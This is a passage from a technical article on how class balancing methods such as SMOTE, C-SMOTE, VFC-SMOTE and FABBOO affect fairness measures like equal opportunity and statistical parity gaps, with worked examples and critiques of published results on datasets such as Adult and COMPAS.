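| Equal opportunity gap | men's TPR − women's TPR | 19.1 points | 15.0 points |
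| False positive rate gap | men's FPR − women's FPR | 4.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Statistical parity gap | men's share − women's share | 14.3 points | 25.1 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | women's share ÷ men's share | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Balanced accuracy rises by more than seven points. Two of the fairness measures improve and the other two get worse.

The thresholds 1.0 and 0 are round numbers, and full balancing would move the threshold slightly less. For two normal classes, *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) gives the most accurate threshold, measured from the midpoint between the classes, as

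(σ² / 2μ) × ln((1 − π) / π)

where 2μ is the distance between the class means, σ the standard deviation and π the share of positives. Balancing makes the logarithm zero, so it lowers the threshold by the whole of this amount. Here the distance is 1.5 and the logarithm is 1.17, so the threshold falls by about 0.78. A classifier that sees only the score would do best with a threshold of about 0.87 before balancing and 0.11 after it. The four fairness measures still move in the same directions, with the equal opportunity gap falling from 19.6 to 16.2 points.

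A classifier that also uses each person's sex would have larger gaps. Because women have a lower base rate, its threshold would be 1.14 for women and 0.81 for men. Balancing lowers both thresholds by 0.78. The equal opportunity gap then falls from about 31 to 28 points, while the false positive rate gap rises from about 8 to 21.

### Why each measure moves as it does

The men's and women's scores follow two bell curves of the same shape, half a unit apart. The gap is close to zero when the threshold is far above both curves, because almost nobody exceeds it, and when it is far below both, because almost everybody does. The gap is largest, at 19.7 points, when the threshold lies midway between the two means and the two rates are equally far from 50%.

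For positives, that midpoint is 0.75. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0 takes it past the midpoint and well below it, so the equal opportunity gap grows slightly and then shrinks. For negatives, the midpoint is −0.75, so the false positive rate gap grows all the way. The band between 0 and 1.0 contains a larger share of positive women than of positive men, but a much larger share of negative men than of negative women.

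Oversampling doesn't always shrink the equal opportunity gap. If only about 2.5% of the same population were positive, with the same mix of groups in each class, the most accurate threshold would be about 2.5. The classifier would then find 6.7% of positive men and 2.3% of positive women, a gap of 4.4 points. Balancing the classes would lower the threshold to about 0.11 and widen the gap to about 16 points. When the positive class is very rare, oversampling can widen the gap because the original classifier finds very few positives in either group.

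*Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) describes the same pattern in health and social statistics. Percentage-point gaps tend to grow as an outcome becomes more common while both groups are below 50%, and to shrink when both are above it. US incomes in 2004 show the first half of this pattern. That year, 17.8% of Black Americans and 7.2% of white Americans had incomes below 75% of the poverty line, a gap of 10.6 points. When the same incomes are compared with 125% of the line, the shares below it are 31.0% and 14.9%, a gap of 16.1 points. The ratio between the shares falls from 2.48 to 2.08.

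Lowering the cut-off for a common outcome can instead narrow the gap between groups. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) simulated different pass marks for the California bar exam, using the scores of 85,727 people who sat it between 2009 and 2018. The gap in pass rates between white and Black examinees was 27.4 percentage points at a pass mark of 1440 and 14.5 at 1300, as one would expect if most people in both groups pass at the lower mark.

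The statistical parity gap in the example combines the changes among positives and negatives. Men's share of positive predictions rises by 27.2 points and women's by 16.3, so the gap grows by almost 11 points. But the disparate impact ratio improves because women's share starts much lower and quadruples, while men's grows 2.4-fold.

The ratio improves only because it counts positive predictions. If an auditor instead divides women's share of negative predictions by men's, the ratio moves away from equality, from 1.18 to 1.47. *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (2017) proves that this happens whenever two groups have normal scores with equal variances. Lowering the cut-off then brings the ratio of success rates closer to 1 and pushes the ratio of failure rates further from 1. The result applies directly to the true positive rates here. Women's TPR rises from 0.62 to 0.82 times men's, but their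 false negative rate also rises from 1.4 to 1.9 times men's. The theorem doesn't automatically cover the shares of positive predictions, because each group's scores are a mixture of two normal distributions, so the figures above come from direct calculation. The paper also shows that the pattern can fail dramatically when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1 instead of equal.

### Who bears the cost

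Among 3,000 people from this population there are 600 positive and 1,400 negative men, and 110 positive and 890 negative women.

| Errors | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive men missed | 300 | 95 |
| Positive women missed | 76 | 34 |
| Negative men predicted positive | 94 | 432 |
| Negative women predicted positive | 20 | 141 |

Suppose that a positive prediction is a benefit, such as a job interview, and that the positives are the qualified applicants. A false negative then harms the applicant who is missed, so the relevant gap is the equal opportunity gap. The lower threshold gives interviews to 205 more qualified men and 42 more qualified women, and this gap narrows. The extra false positives mostly burden the employer, who interviews 459 more unqualified people. If the number of interviews is limited, though, qualified applicants of both sexes also face more competition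 from unqualified ones.

If the prediction is instead a fraud flag, the false positives are innocent people under investigation. The lower threshold flags 31% of innocent men and 16% of innocent women, up from 7% and 2%. The gap that matters to them, the difference in false positive rates, has more than tripled. The narrower equal opportunity gap means only that the system catches guilty men and guilty women at more similar rates.

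Men bear this burden in the example because their scores are higher. In the United States the same pattern often affects Black defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) discusses this using COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. It argues that if courts detain everyone with a score of 8 or above, the false positive rate will necessarily be higher for Black defendants, who have the higher base rate. Under one shared threshold, a group with a higher base rate usually does have a higher false positive rate, as it does here, but not necessarily, because a group whose outcomes the tool could predict perfectly would have no false positives whatever its base rate.

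The paper then describes a hypothetical programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Under a shared threshold, Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, but a false positive would now be someone who receives money. Equalizing the rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, which would deny some of them the money.

### How class proportions affect the fairness measures

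The rates above are exact because they describe a whole population. Researchers have to estimate such rates from a test set, where a rare class makes the estimates of some gaps unreliable.

Brzezinski and colleagues calculated six fairness measures for each of their 553,270,671 confusion matrices. They compared how the values were distributed at different shares of positives and of the protected group to see which measures these shares affect most. Three of the measures are the gaps used above, including the false positive rate gap, which they call predictive equality. The other three are accuracy equality, which compares the groups' accuracy, and positive and negative predictive parity, which compare how often positive and negative predictions are right.

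They checked eight properties, and the measures turned out to behave in pairs.

| Property | Accuracy equality, statistical parity | Equal opportunity, false positive rate gap | Positive and negative predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for any share of positives | no | no | no |
| Same distribution for any group sizes | no | yes, apart from undefined values | no |
| Many possible values at any proportions | yes | no | no |
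| Symmetric around a gap of zero | yes | yes | no |
| Same behavior if the classes swap sizes | yes | no | no |
| Same behavior if the groups swap sizes | yes | yes | no |
| Steady chance of a gap of exactly zero | yes | no | no |
| When the measure is undefined | only if a group is empty | at extreme group sizes or if the relevant class is rare | at extreme group sizes |

Class imbalance can affect any fairness measure, but accuracy equality can remain informative when equal opportunity does not. If two groups of 28 people each contain one positive person, each group's TPR can only be 0% or 100%. The equal opportunity gap can then only be −100, 0 or 100 points, and it is exactly zero in two of the four possible outcomes. The accuracy gap can take 57 different values because it uses all 28 people in each group. The false positive rate gap becomes unreliable when negatives, rather than positives,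 are few.

In an experiment on the Adult dataset, the share of high earners ranged from 1% to 99%, with equal numbers of women and men. The six classifiers were k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network, all with default settings. Accuracy equality and statistical parity were the most stable measures, and the two predictive parities were the least stable. Changing the share of women, with equal numbers of high and low earners, made much less difference.

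The researchers acknowledge that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often gaps are zero or undefined, and that they tested real classifiers on only one dataset. Stability is also not enough reason to choose a measure, because accuracy can be misleading within groups, as it was on Adult. In the normal-score example with a threshold of 1.0, accuracy is ten points higher for women, although the classifier misses 69% of positive women and 50% of positive men.

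### One woman and five points

If a test set contains 20 women in the positive class, each accounts for 5 points of the women's TPR. Changing the prediction for one of them can therefore move the equal opportunity gap by more than the 4.2-point improvement in the normal-score example. At a 10% share of high earners, the samples of Brzezinski and colleagues contained 55 high-earning women, of whom about 18 were in the test set.

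Chance alone produces much larger differences than one person does. If the true TPR is 69%, an estimate from 20 positive women has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about 10 points. If the test set also has 112 positive men, the same proportion as in Adult, the standard error of the change in the equal opportunity gap is about 12 points, almost three times the 4.2-point change itself. The test set would need about 640 positive women, and proportionally more men, for that change to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for telling an effect from noise.

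A third of the full Adult file contains only about 590 high-earning women, so a single test can barely detect an improvement of that size, even with this much-used dataset. The same third contains about 4,800 low-earning women, and the standard error of the change in the false positive rate gap is only about 0.7 points. Repeating the split into training and test data, as Brzezinski and colleagues did fifty times, averages out the random variation between splits but reuses the same women.

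## What did experiments on fixed datasets find when SMOTE was applied?

Whether balancing widens a gap depends on where each group's cases lie, so researchers have to test it on real data. Chakraborty and colleagues did this in 2021 with ten datasets about people, including Adult, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, several credit files and a US survey of medical care known as MEPS. They trained logistic regression, random forests (many decision trees that vote) and support vector machines, which separate the classes with the widest possible margin. They split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth and rotated the parts. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds and reported medians. They altered only the training data, so the test data kept their original class proportions.

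### Logistic regression on Adult

The fullest comparison of balancing techniques uses logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. KMeans-SMOTE is a variant that clusters the data before generating new points. The paper reports true and false positive rates but not balanced accuracy, so the balanced accuracy below is an approximation calculated from their medians. Gaps are in percentage points.

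| Treatment | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Statistical parity gap | One minus disparate impact ratio | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 7% | 67.5% | 24 | 21 | 0.56 | 12 |
| Random undersampling | 74% | 23% | 75.5% | 36 | 37 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Random oversampling | 74% | 24% | 75.0% | 34 | 35 | 0.64 | 8 |
| SMOTE | 70% | 25% | 72.5% | 37 | 33 | 0.58 | 17 |
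| KMeans-SMOTE | 73% | 24% | 74.5% | 35 | 36 | 0.62 | 8 |

All four techniques raise balanced accuracy by 5 to 8 points. They also widen the equal opportunity gap by 10 to 13 points and the statistical parity gap by 12 to 16.

With SMOTE, the classifier finds a larger share of high earners of both sexes, but the increase is larger for men. Men are about 85% of the high earners, so the overall rate and the gap between the sexes give approximate rates for each. Without treatment, the classifier finds about 46% of high-earning men and 22% of high-earning women. After SMOTE, it finds about 76% and 39%, increases of about 30 and 17 points.

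A lower threshold alone probably can't explain this. If the scores of high-earning men and women followed bell curves of the same shape, rates of 46% and 22% would put the curves about 0.68 standard deviations apart, and no threshold could open a gap wider than 26 points. Real scores needn't follow bell curves, but a gap of 37 points suggests that balancing also changed the weight the logistic regression gave to each feature.

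The paper's SMOTE row lists an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) of 0.64, but the printed precision of 49% and true positive rate of 70% give 0.58. In the other rows, the F1 score matches the printed precision and true positive rate to within about 0.02. The finding of a wider equal opportunity gap doesn't depend on the SMOTE row, because the other three techniques produced nearly the same gap.

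### Why the average odds difference is a poor guide

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude from this table that all four techniques increase the bias scores, but the last column shows that only SMOTE worsens the average odds difference. The other three techniques reduce it from 12 points to 8 or 9.

Because this measure averages signed differences, opposite gaps can cancel. Under random undersampling, women's true positive rate is 36 points below men's. For the average gap to be 9 points, women's false positive rate would have to be 18 points above men's, because (−36 + 18) / 2 = −9. The apparent improvement would then come from a second disparity offsetting half of the first. The classifier would still miss high-earning women much more often than high-earning men, and it would wrongly label low-earning women as high earners much more often than low-earning men.

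The rest of the row rules this reading out. With those rates, about 35% of both women and men would receive a positive prediction, so the statistical parity gap would be close to zero, but the table gives 37 points. A gap of 37 points implies that men's false positive rate is about 27 points above women's and that the average odds difference is about 32 points. The same gap implies a disparate impact ratio of about 0.22, but the table implies 0.39. Each figure is a separate median, which can explain small mismatches but not these. The average odds column probably contains an error, so it is not evidence that balancing made the classifier fairer.

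Averaging the absolute gaps prevents the cancellation but still merges two different errors, so reporting the gaps separately is more informative.

### The learner changes the result

Chakraborty and colleagues also state that SMOTE "consistently increases bias scores" across learners. The table below gives the equal opportunity gap, in points, before and after SMOTE for the three datasets where they report both.

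| Dataset and protected attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 24 → 37 | 17 → 16 | 24 → 52 |
| Adult, race | 15 → 19 | 16 → 12 | 11 → 12 |
| COMPAS, sex | 14 → 19 | 18 → 22 | 15 → 21 |
| COMPAS, race | 11 → 16 | 17 → 13 | 14 → 12 |
| MEPS-16, race | 10 → 11 | 12 → 19 | 10 → 18 |

The gap widens in eleven of the fifteen comparisons and narrows in four. The statistical parity gap also widens in eleven.

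The random forest on Adult is the clearest exception. With sex as the protected attribute, SMOTE raised its balanced accuracy from about 72.5% to 77%. The equal opportunity and statistical parity gaps fell from 17 to 16 points, the average odds difference from 9 to 8, and one minus the disparate impact ratio from 0.33 to 0.32. These decreases are too small to count as improvements, but none of the gaps widened. The forest's false positive rate rose by one point, compared with 18 for logistic regression. In Andersen's clinical study, SMOTE likewise shifted the predictions of boosted trees much less than those of logistic regression. Random forests are not always an exception, though, as the result on MEPS-16 shows.

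The contrast also weakens their explanation that balancing damages fairness by making the protected attribute more unbalanced. SMOTE changes the Adult training data in the same way whichever classifier is trained on it, but the equal opportunity gap for sex grew by 28 points with a support vector machine and by 13 with logistic regression, and shrank by one with a random forest. So the composition of the training data can't determine the gap by itself.

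The two classes in COMPAS are almost the same size (3,963 people who did not reoffend and 3,251 who did), so SMOTE has little imbalance to correct, and balanced accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. The equal opportunity gap between the sexes still widened by 4 to 6 points with every learner. SMOTE also lowered the false positive rate in all six COMPAS comparisons, whereas it raised the rate on Adult. This is probably because Chakraborty and colleagues treat not reoffending, the larger class, as the positive one, so SMOTE adds negatives.

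Chakraborty and colleagues say they saw a similar pattern on the other datasets but omit those results for lack of space. Their summary of all ten datasets compares SMOTE with Fair-SMOTE, their own group-aware method, but not with an untreated classifier.

### A test by one of SMOTE's inventors

Dablain and colleagues, who include Nitesh Chawla, the lead author of the original SMOTE paper, compared SMOTE with no treatment, two methods designed for fairness and their own group-aware oversampler. They used the German Credit, Adult and COMPAS datasets, with gender as the protected attribute, and averaged the results over five held-out parts of each. Their "Equal Odds" column matches the gap in true positive rates, although their printed formula also adds the gap in false positive rates.

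| Dataset and learner | Balanced accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, support vector machine | 64.9% → 70.6% | 7.5 → 2.5 | 13.6 → 8.1 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 64.7% → 71.6% | 14.4 → 10.5 | 7.3 → 6.9 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 70.5% → 80.4% | 31.1 → 32.6 | 6.7 → 29.3 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 67.7% → 76.0% | 31.9 → 27.0 | 7.3 → 37.8 |
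| COMPAS, support vector machine | 66.4% → 67.0% | 25.0 → 25.2 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 66.5% → 67.3% | 15.5 → 19.6 | 27.0 → 25.8 |

SMOTE had the highest balanced accuracy of all the methods in all six tests, but Dablain and colleagues write that it "often does not produce fair results with respect to protected groups". The strongest example is the Adult dataset, where SMOTE raised the support vector machine's balanced accuracy by almost ten points but widened the gap in false positive rates between groups from about 7 points to 29.

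With logistic regression on the Adult dataset, SMOTE narrowed the equal opportunity gap by 5 points and widened the false positive rate gap by 30. Both gaps moved in the same directions as in the example with normally distributed scores. The average odds difference rose from 20 to 32 points, so that figure alone does not show that one gap narrowed.

Chakraborty and colleagues saw the equal opportunity gap widen by 13 points with the same dataset, learner and protected attribute. The two teams prepared the data differently: Chakraborty and colleagues dropped rows with missing values and turned continuous features such as age into categories, while Dablain and colleagues kept the unprotected features as numbers. Before SMOTE, their classifiers had gaps of 24 and 32 points. Neither team tested whether data preparation explains the disagreement, so it remains uncertain whether SMOTE widens or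 narrows this gap on Adult, even for one simple learner. There is stronger evidence that SMOTE widens the false positive rate gap. Dablain and colleagues measured a large increase, and the parity figures of Chakraborty and colleagues imply one.

Dablain and colleagues also propose a combined score, Fair Utility, which multiplies balanced accuracy by the average of two terms: 1 minus the absolute gap in true positive rates and 1 minus the absolute gap in false positive rates. SMOTE scores higher than no treatment on German Credit, where logistic regression rises from 0.58 to 0.65. It scores lower on Adult, where logistic regression falls from 0.54 to 0.51, and slightly lower on COMPAS.

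The improvement on German Credit may be partly noise. The dataset has only 1,000 people, including 109 women with bad credit and 201 with good credit. The standard error of a single gap is roughly four to six points, and SMOTE narrowed the gaps by at most 5.5 points. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021), which tested data-preparation steps one by one, found that sampling techniques, including SMOTE, were the most unfair steps and increased bias in three of four datasets. On German Credit, the effect varied by classifier, and a decision tree favoured men most after both oversampling and undersampling.

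### Recent tests rarely use plain SMOTE

Several later studies use the name SMOTE for methods that take account of groups. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* compared five generators of artificial rows, including SMOTE-NC, on four datasets, with XGBoost (a form of boosted trees) as the classifier. The researchers generated rows separately for women and men, so none of their settings is the original 2002 SMOTE, which ignores groups.

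On Adult, balancing the classes within each sex with SMOTE-NC changed little. The equal opportunity gap fell from 5.9 to 5.2 points, the statistical parity gap rose from 17.8 to 18.1, and the score that the paper calls ROC AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.788. That score is probably balanced accuracy, because ROC AUC computed from yes-or-no predictions equals balanced accuracy, and another study measured a balanced accuracy of 0.797 for untreated XGBoost on Adult. SMOTE-NC could not run on the fourth dataset, a Dutch census, because all of its features are categorical.

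The other study, *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (Gittlin, 2025), also ran SMOTE separately within each group, with race as the protected attribute on the Adult dataset. With logistic regression, SMOTE raised overall balanced accuracy from 67.4% to 73.8%, but the worst-served group's only from 66.5% to 66.8%. With histogram-based gradient boosting, another tree method, overall balanced accuracy rose by 0.6 points and the worst-served group's by almost 5.

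These studies do agree on how much balanced accuracy SMOTE adds to logistic regression on Adult. In the three papers that allow the comparison, balanced accuracy is 67.5%, 67.7% and 67.4% without SMOTE, and SMOTE adds 5 to 8 points. Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, tested ten datasets and five learners with fifty random seeds each, but they state that "SMOTE" in their paper always means the Fair-SMOTE generator, so their results can't establish what plain SMOTE does.

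### Credit, customer churn and health care

*Measuring fairness of synthetic oversampling on credit datasets*, which Marcos Raimundo of the University of Campinas presented at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023, examined gender gaps on four credit datasets. Synthetic oversampling affected both performance and fairness more when the classifier was weak, and according to the study it can amplify or even create bias. *Investigating the Impact of Synthetic Data Balancing Techniques on Fairness*, a student thesis from the University of Twente, had more favourable results on credit risk, where both of its balancing techniques reduced disparities between groups. The techniques modestly improved the predictions of logistic regression but barely improved those of XGBoost.

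The same experiment can show fairness improving on one measure and worsening on another. *Utilizing data sampling techniques on algorithmic fairness for customer churn prediction* tested random over- and undersampling on models that predict which customers will leave a company. With a random forest, oversampling widened the statistical parity gap from 3.5 to 4.7 points, but moved the disparate impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.91, much closer to equality. The gap also widened and the ratio also moved closer to equality with LightGBM, gradient boosting and XGBoost. This pattern is expected from the arithmetic of balancing when both groups start with low shares of positive predictions.

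The change in the churn study is suspiciously large, however. The random forest's gap and ratio imply that it made positive predictions for about 20% and 17% of the two groups before oversampling and 53% and 48% afterwards. The researchers may have balanced the test data as well as the training data, a mistake that Intharah and colleagues found in 46 of the 110 SMOTE applications they read in full. Gaps measured on balanced test data don't describe the population in which people would use the classifier.

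Health care gives the most favourable evidence. Intharah and colleagues searched only PubMed, an index of medical research, for studies that compared models trained on oversampled data with models trained on the original data. Of the five studies that measured disparities between groups, four reported smaller disparities after oversampling and one reported mixed effects. AI systems screened the titles and abstracts, with one system reading each record. The review included any kind of oversampling, so some of the five studies may have balanced groups as well as classes. Intharah and colleagues conclude that the effect on fairness between demographic groups is "not settled".

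### A few datasets, none with a very rare class

Most of the published results come from Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. The income cut-off in Adult is unusually high for women, and German Credit is small. The smaller class makes up 24% of Adult, 30% of German Credit and 45% of COMPAS, so these experiments provide little evidence about fraud or rare diseases, where people are most tempted to use SMOTE.

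*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) simulated two groups of 3,000 people and cut the positives in one group from 1,500 to 30, while the other kept 1,500. As the positives became scarcer, the equal opportunity gap first grew and then shrank even without a remedy, because the classifier found fewer and fewer positives in both groups, as in the normal-score example with 2.5% positives.

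SMOTE's effect on predictive performance in one dataset can be a poor guide to its effect in others. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) began with a fraud dataset on which SMOTE lowered the F1 score of logistic regression by 9.2 points and that of a random forest by 2.3. Across 45 tasks, SMOTE combined with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 7.6 points on average. It helped in 138 of 180 pairings of dataset and model and hurt in 39. The gain depended heavily on the model and was 17 points for a small neural network, 9 for a random forest and almost nothing for logistic regression. The study did not measure gaps between groups. Chakraborty and colleagues and Dablain and colleagues did, but each published results for plain SMOTE on only three datasets, two of which appeared in both papers.

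## What happens when the data arrive as a stream?

The experiments so far trained each classifier on a complete dataset. A bank that screens card payments never has one, because payments keep arriving and both customers and fraudsters change their habits. Plain SMOTE cannot run on such a stream because it searches the whole rare class for neighbours before training begins.

In a data stream, the classifier predicts each example's label as the example arrives. It then receives the true label and learns from the example before seeing the next one. Researchers score these predictions, so every example is used first for testing and then for training. They call this prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation. Early predictions, made when the classifier has seen only a few dozen examples, count as much as later ones.

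### Concept drift and a rare class that can change

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that the examples come from. An income classifier used for thirty years with a fixed cut-off of 50,000 dollars would face several forms of it. As wages rose with prices, the share of people above the cut-off would grow. The mix of ages and occupations among high earners would shift. The same job with the same hours would go from being labelled low-income to high-income. In *VFC-SMOTE*, Bernardo and Della Valle treat a change in the link between features and label as the most critical form, because the classifier's learned boundary no longer applies.

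If the cut-off stayed fixed for long enough, most people would be above it and low earners would become the rare class. In *C-SMOTE*, Bernardo, Gomes and colleagues give the example of diagnosing COVID-19 from symptoms, where cases were rare at first and then became more common. A program that balances a stream therefore has to keep checking which class is rare and how rare it is.

### How C-SMOTE works

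C-SMOTE (Continuous SMOTE), published in 2020, works alongside any stream classifier. It goes through these steps for each new example.

1. The classifier predicts the example's label and then trains on the example with its true label.
2. C-SMOTE stores the example in a window of recent examples and adds one to the count for its class.
3. It passes the class label to ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a drift detector. ADWIN drops the older part of its window when the average there differs from the average in the rest by more than chance would explain. C-SMOTE shortens its own window and counts to match.
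4. It compares the counts to see which class is currently the rare one.
5. If the window holds too few rare examples (fewer than ten in the experiments), it waits for the next example.
6. Otherwise it works out the rare class's share of the window, including synthetic examples, and adds new ones until the share reaches a target, which is one half for full balance. For each new example it picks a stored rare example at random as the seed and interpolates as SMOTE does. The classifier trains on the new example straight away.

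In a shuffled Adult dataset, the tenth high earner arrives after about 42 people. The window then holds ten high earners and 32 low earners, so C-SMOTE creates 22 synthetic high earners at once, about two from each seed. After that, it adds roughly one synthetic high earner for each new low earner and skips one whenever a real high earner arrives.

C-SMOTE separately counts the real and synthetic examples in each class, and how many times each stored example has served as a seed, but it doesn't count women or men. ADWIN monitors only the class label, so it can detect a change in the share of high earners but not a change in the share of women among them. It also can't detect a change in high earners' other characteristics unless the share of high earners changes too. The classifier may have its own drift detector for such changes.

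In the long run, women make up about 15% of the seeds on Adult, the same as their share of the real high earners, and the earlier arithmetic for SMOTE applies. In a short window the share can be quite different. If the seeds for the first burst are ten high earners drawn at random from Adult, all ten will be men about 19% of the time. The same can happen whenever ADWIN cuts the window down to a few rare examples.

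Bernardo and colleagues tested C-SMOTE with five learners on two synthetic and eight real datasets. One learner was the Hoeffding adaptive tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive and replaces branches that stop performing well. On data about a bank's marketing calls, C-SMOTE raised this tree's true positive rate from 31% to 64% and lowered its true negative rate from 97% to 85%. The changes were much larger for naive Bayes, which multiplies together separate probabilities for each feature, on a credit dataset. Its true positive rate rose from 7% to 78%, and its true negative rate fell from 98% to 36%. On card fraud, where only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, C-SMOTE slightly lowered the true positive rate of an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of stream trees. These results are broken down by class, but not by sex or any other group.

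### VFC-SMOTE stores summaries instead of examples

C-SMOTE is slow and uses a lot of memory because it keeps whole examples and searches them for neighbours. Bernardo and Della Valle report that it sometimes needed ten times the memory and a thousand times the running time of other methods for imbalanced streams. Their replacement, VFC-SMOTE (Very Fast Continuous SMOTE), keeps a Hoeffding adaptive tree whose leaves store only summary statistics. For each class and each numeric feature, a leaf records the mean, variance, minimum and maximum. For each categorical feature, it records how often each value has occurred.

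VFC-SMOTE creates an example by picking a leaf at random, with a higher chance for leaves that have received more examples. It draws each numeric feature from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with fixed ends, which it fits to the recorded mean and variance and stretches between the minimum and maximum. Each categorical feature takes the most frequent value among the leaf's rare examples. Unlike SMOTE, the method doesn't use seeds or neighbours.

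If the data include a sex column, this rule for categories could have a large effect. In any leaf where most high earners are men, every synthetic high earner is a man. If men were the majority of high earners in every leaf, fully balancing Adult would reduce women's share of high earners in the training data from 15.1% to 4.8%, whereas plain SMOTE leaves it unchanged. But the tree could also split on the family column, and a leaf for wives would then produce only women. The effect therefore depends on the tree. The VFC-SMOTE experiments measured performance for each class but not for each group, and the counters in both VFC-SMOTE and C-SMOTE record only classes.

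### FABBOO adjusts for classes and groups separately

In *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021) presented FABBOO (fairness- and class-imbalance-aware boosting), a method that handles both problems. Boosting trains a series of small classifiers, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. FABBOO's small classifiers are adaptive Hoeffding trees, which allow it to follow concept drift.

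FABBOO adjusts for class imbalance by reweighting examples, without creating new ones or taking sex into account. It keeps a running share of positives, p, in which recent examples count most. It divides the weight of each positive example by 2p and the weight of each negative one by 2(1 − p). The published formula uses the difference between the two shares but is equivalent. With 25% positives, a positive example counts double and a negative one counts two thirds, so the two classes have equal total weight.

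The balancing is weaker than the formula suggests when positives are very rare. The experiments used a decay factor of 0.9, which gives the running share a memory of roughly ten examples. FABBOO updates the share before it sets the weight, so p is at least 10% whenever a positive arrives, and no positive example can get a weight above five. On KDD Census, which has about 15 negatives per positive, positives typically get about six times the weight of negatives.

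The second adjustment moves the decision threshold for the protected group. FABBOO first calculates how many more positive predictions women would need for parity:

extra women = (women seen so far × men's share predicted positive) − women predicted positive so far

Suppose FABBOO has seen 1,000 men and 500 women, and has predicted 200 of the men and 90 of the women to be positive. For parity with the men's 20% rate, it would have to predict 500 × 20% − 90 = 10 more women to be positive. It looks through a window of recent women who were actually positive, ranks the ones it missed by score and uses the tenth highest score as the women's threshold. If that score is 0.41, women now need 0.41 for a positive prediction while men still need 0.5. For equal opportunity, the calculation is the same but includes only people who were actually positive. A third version compares the groups on people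 who were actually negative.

FABBOO can lower the threshold for women but cannot adjust the one for men, so it cannot correct a gap that turns against men. Badar, Fisichella and colleagues (2022) address this limitation with a later method in *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes*.

### Why FABBOO counts from the start of the stream

Iosifidis and colleagues argue that small amounts of unfairness can add up. They cite research in which the wage gap between Black and white college graduates was small at hiring and grew over the years. FABBOO therefore measures the gap between groups over all predictions since the stream began.

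This cumulative gap is an average, so a steady gap of two points is still two points after a million people. The number of people affected does grow, and so does the certainty that the gap is real. In a window of 1,000 people from Adult, the gap in predictions has a standard error of about two points, so nobody could tell a steady two-point gap from noise in any single window. After 100,000 people, the standard error is about 0.2 points.

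To test the idea, they ran a version of FABBOO that corrects only the gap in the latest 1,000 examples. On Adult, this version ended with a cumulative parity gap of 17.0 points and a balanced accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 0.2 points and 76.3% for the full method. Its threshold swung widely, and it labelled 99% of high earners and about 75% of low earners as high earners. An older method, massaging, which swaps some training labels in blocks of 1,000 examples, left a gap of 23.7 points, wider than the 17.8 points of an untreated booster. The comparison between the two versions of FABBOO is more informative, since they differ only in how far back they measure the gap.

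A cumulative gap of zero can still leave disparities within each period, though. Suppose a lender approves 30% of men throughout, but 20% of women in the first year and 40% in the second. With equal numbers of women in both years, the cumulative gap is zero. Yet the women the lender turned down in the first year still have no loans, and men in the second year are approved less often than women.

### Results on nine datasets

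The 2021 comparison covers eight real datasets and one synthetic one. The protected attribute is sex in most of them, race in COMPAS and marital status in Bank. FABBOO is compared with the two earlier fairness methods, C-SMOTE combined with an adaptive random forest, and OSBoost, the untreated booster on which FABBOO builds. The table below shows the version of FABBOO that aims at statistical parity. A negative gap means that the protected group received positive predictions more often.

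| Dataset | Positives | Balanced accuracy, untreated booster | Balanced accuracy, C-SMOTE | Balanced accuracy, FABBOO | Parity gap, C-SMOTE | Parity gap, FABBOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25% | 73.9% | 78.1% | 76.3% | 32.4 | 0.2 |
| Bank | 12% | 64.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| KDD Census | 6% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 79.0% | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Law School | 10% | 57.2% | 76.6% | 74.1% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
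| Default | 22% | 63.3% | 59.3% | 67.5% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| NYPD | 21% | 52.2% | 56.2% | 62.1% | −14.8 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS | 47% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 64.3% | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Loan | 44% | 68.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Synthetic | 24% | 63.4% | 67.8% | 68.3% | 26.1 | 0.2 |

The paper's list of datasets gives "<50K" as the positive class for Adult and KDD Census. This is a mistake, because the class ratios in the same list show that the positive class is the smaller one, so it must be the high earners.

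On Adult, C-SMOTE had the best balanced accuracy of all the methods. FABBOO's was 1.8 points lower, but its parity gap was only 0.2 points, compared with 32.4 for C-SMOTE. On Bank and KDD Census, FABBOO matched or slightly beat C-SMOTE on balanced accuracy and had a much smaller parity gap. Averaged over the nine datasets, their balanced accuracies were within about one point of each other.

C-SMOTE did worst on Default, a dataset about missed credit card payments, where it lowered balanced accuracy by four points compared with the untreated booster. It found 81% of the people who defaulted but also flagged about 62% of those who did not. Its parity gap was only 2.0 points, but it predicted default for about two thirds of all people, so the small gap is weak evidence that it treated the groups equally.

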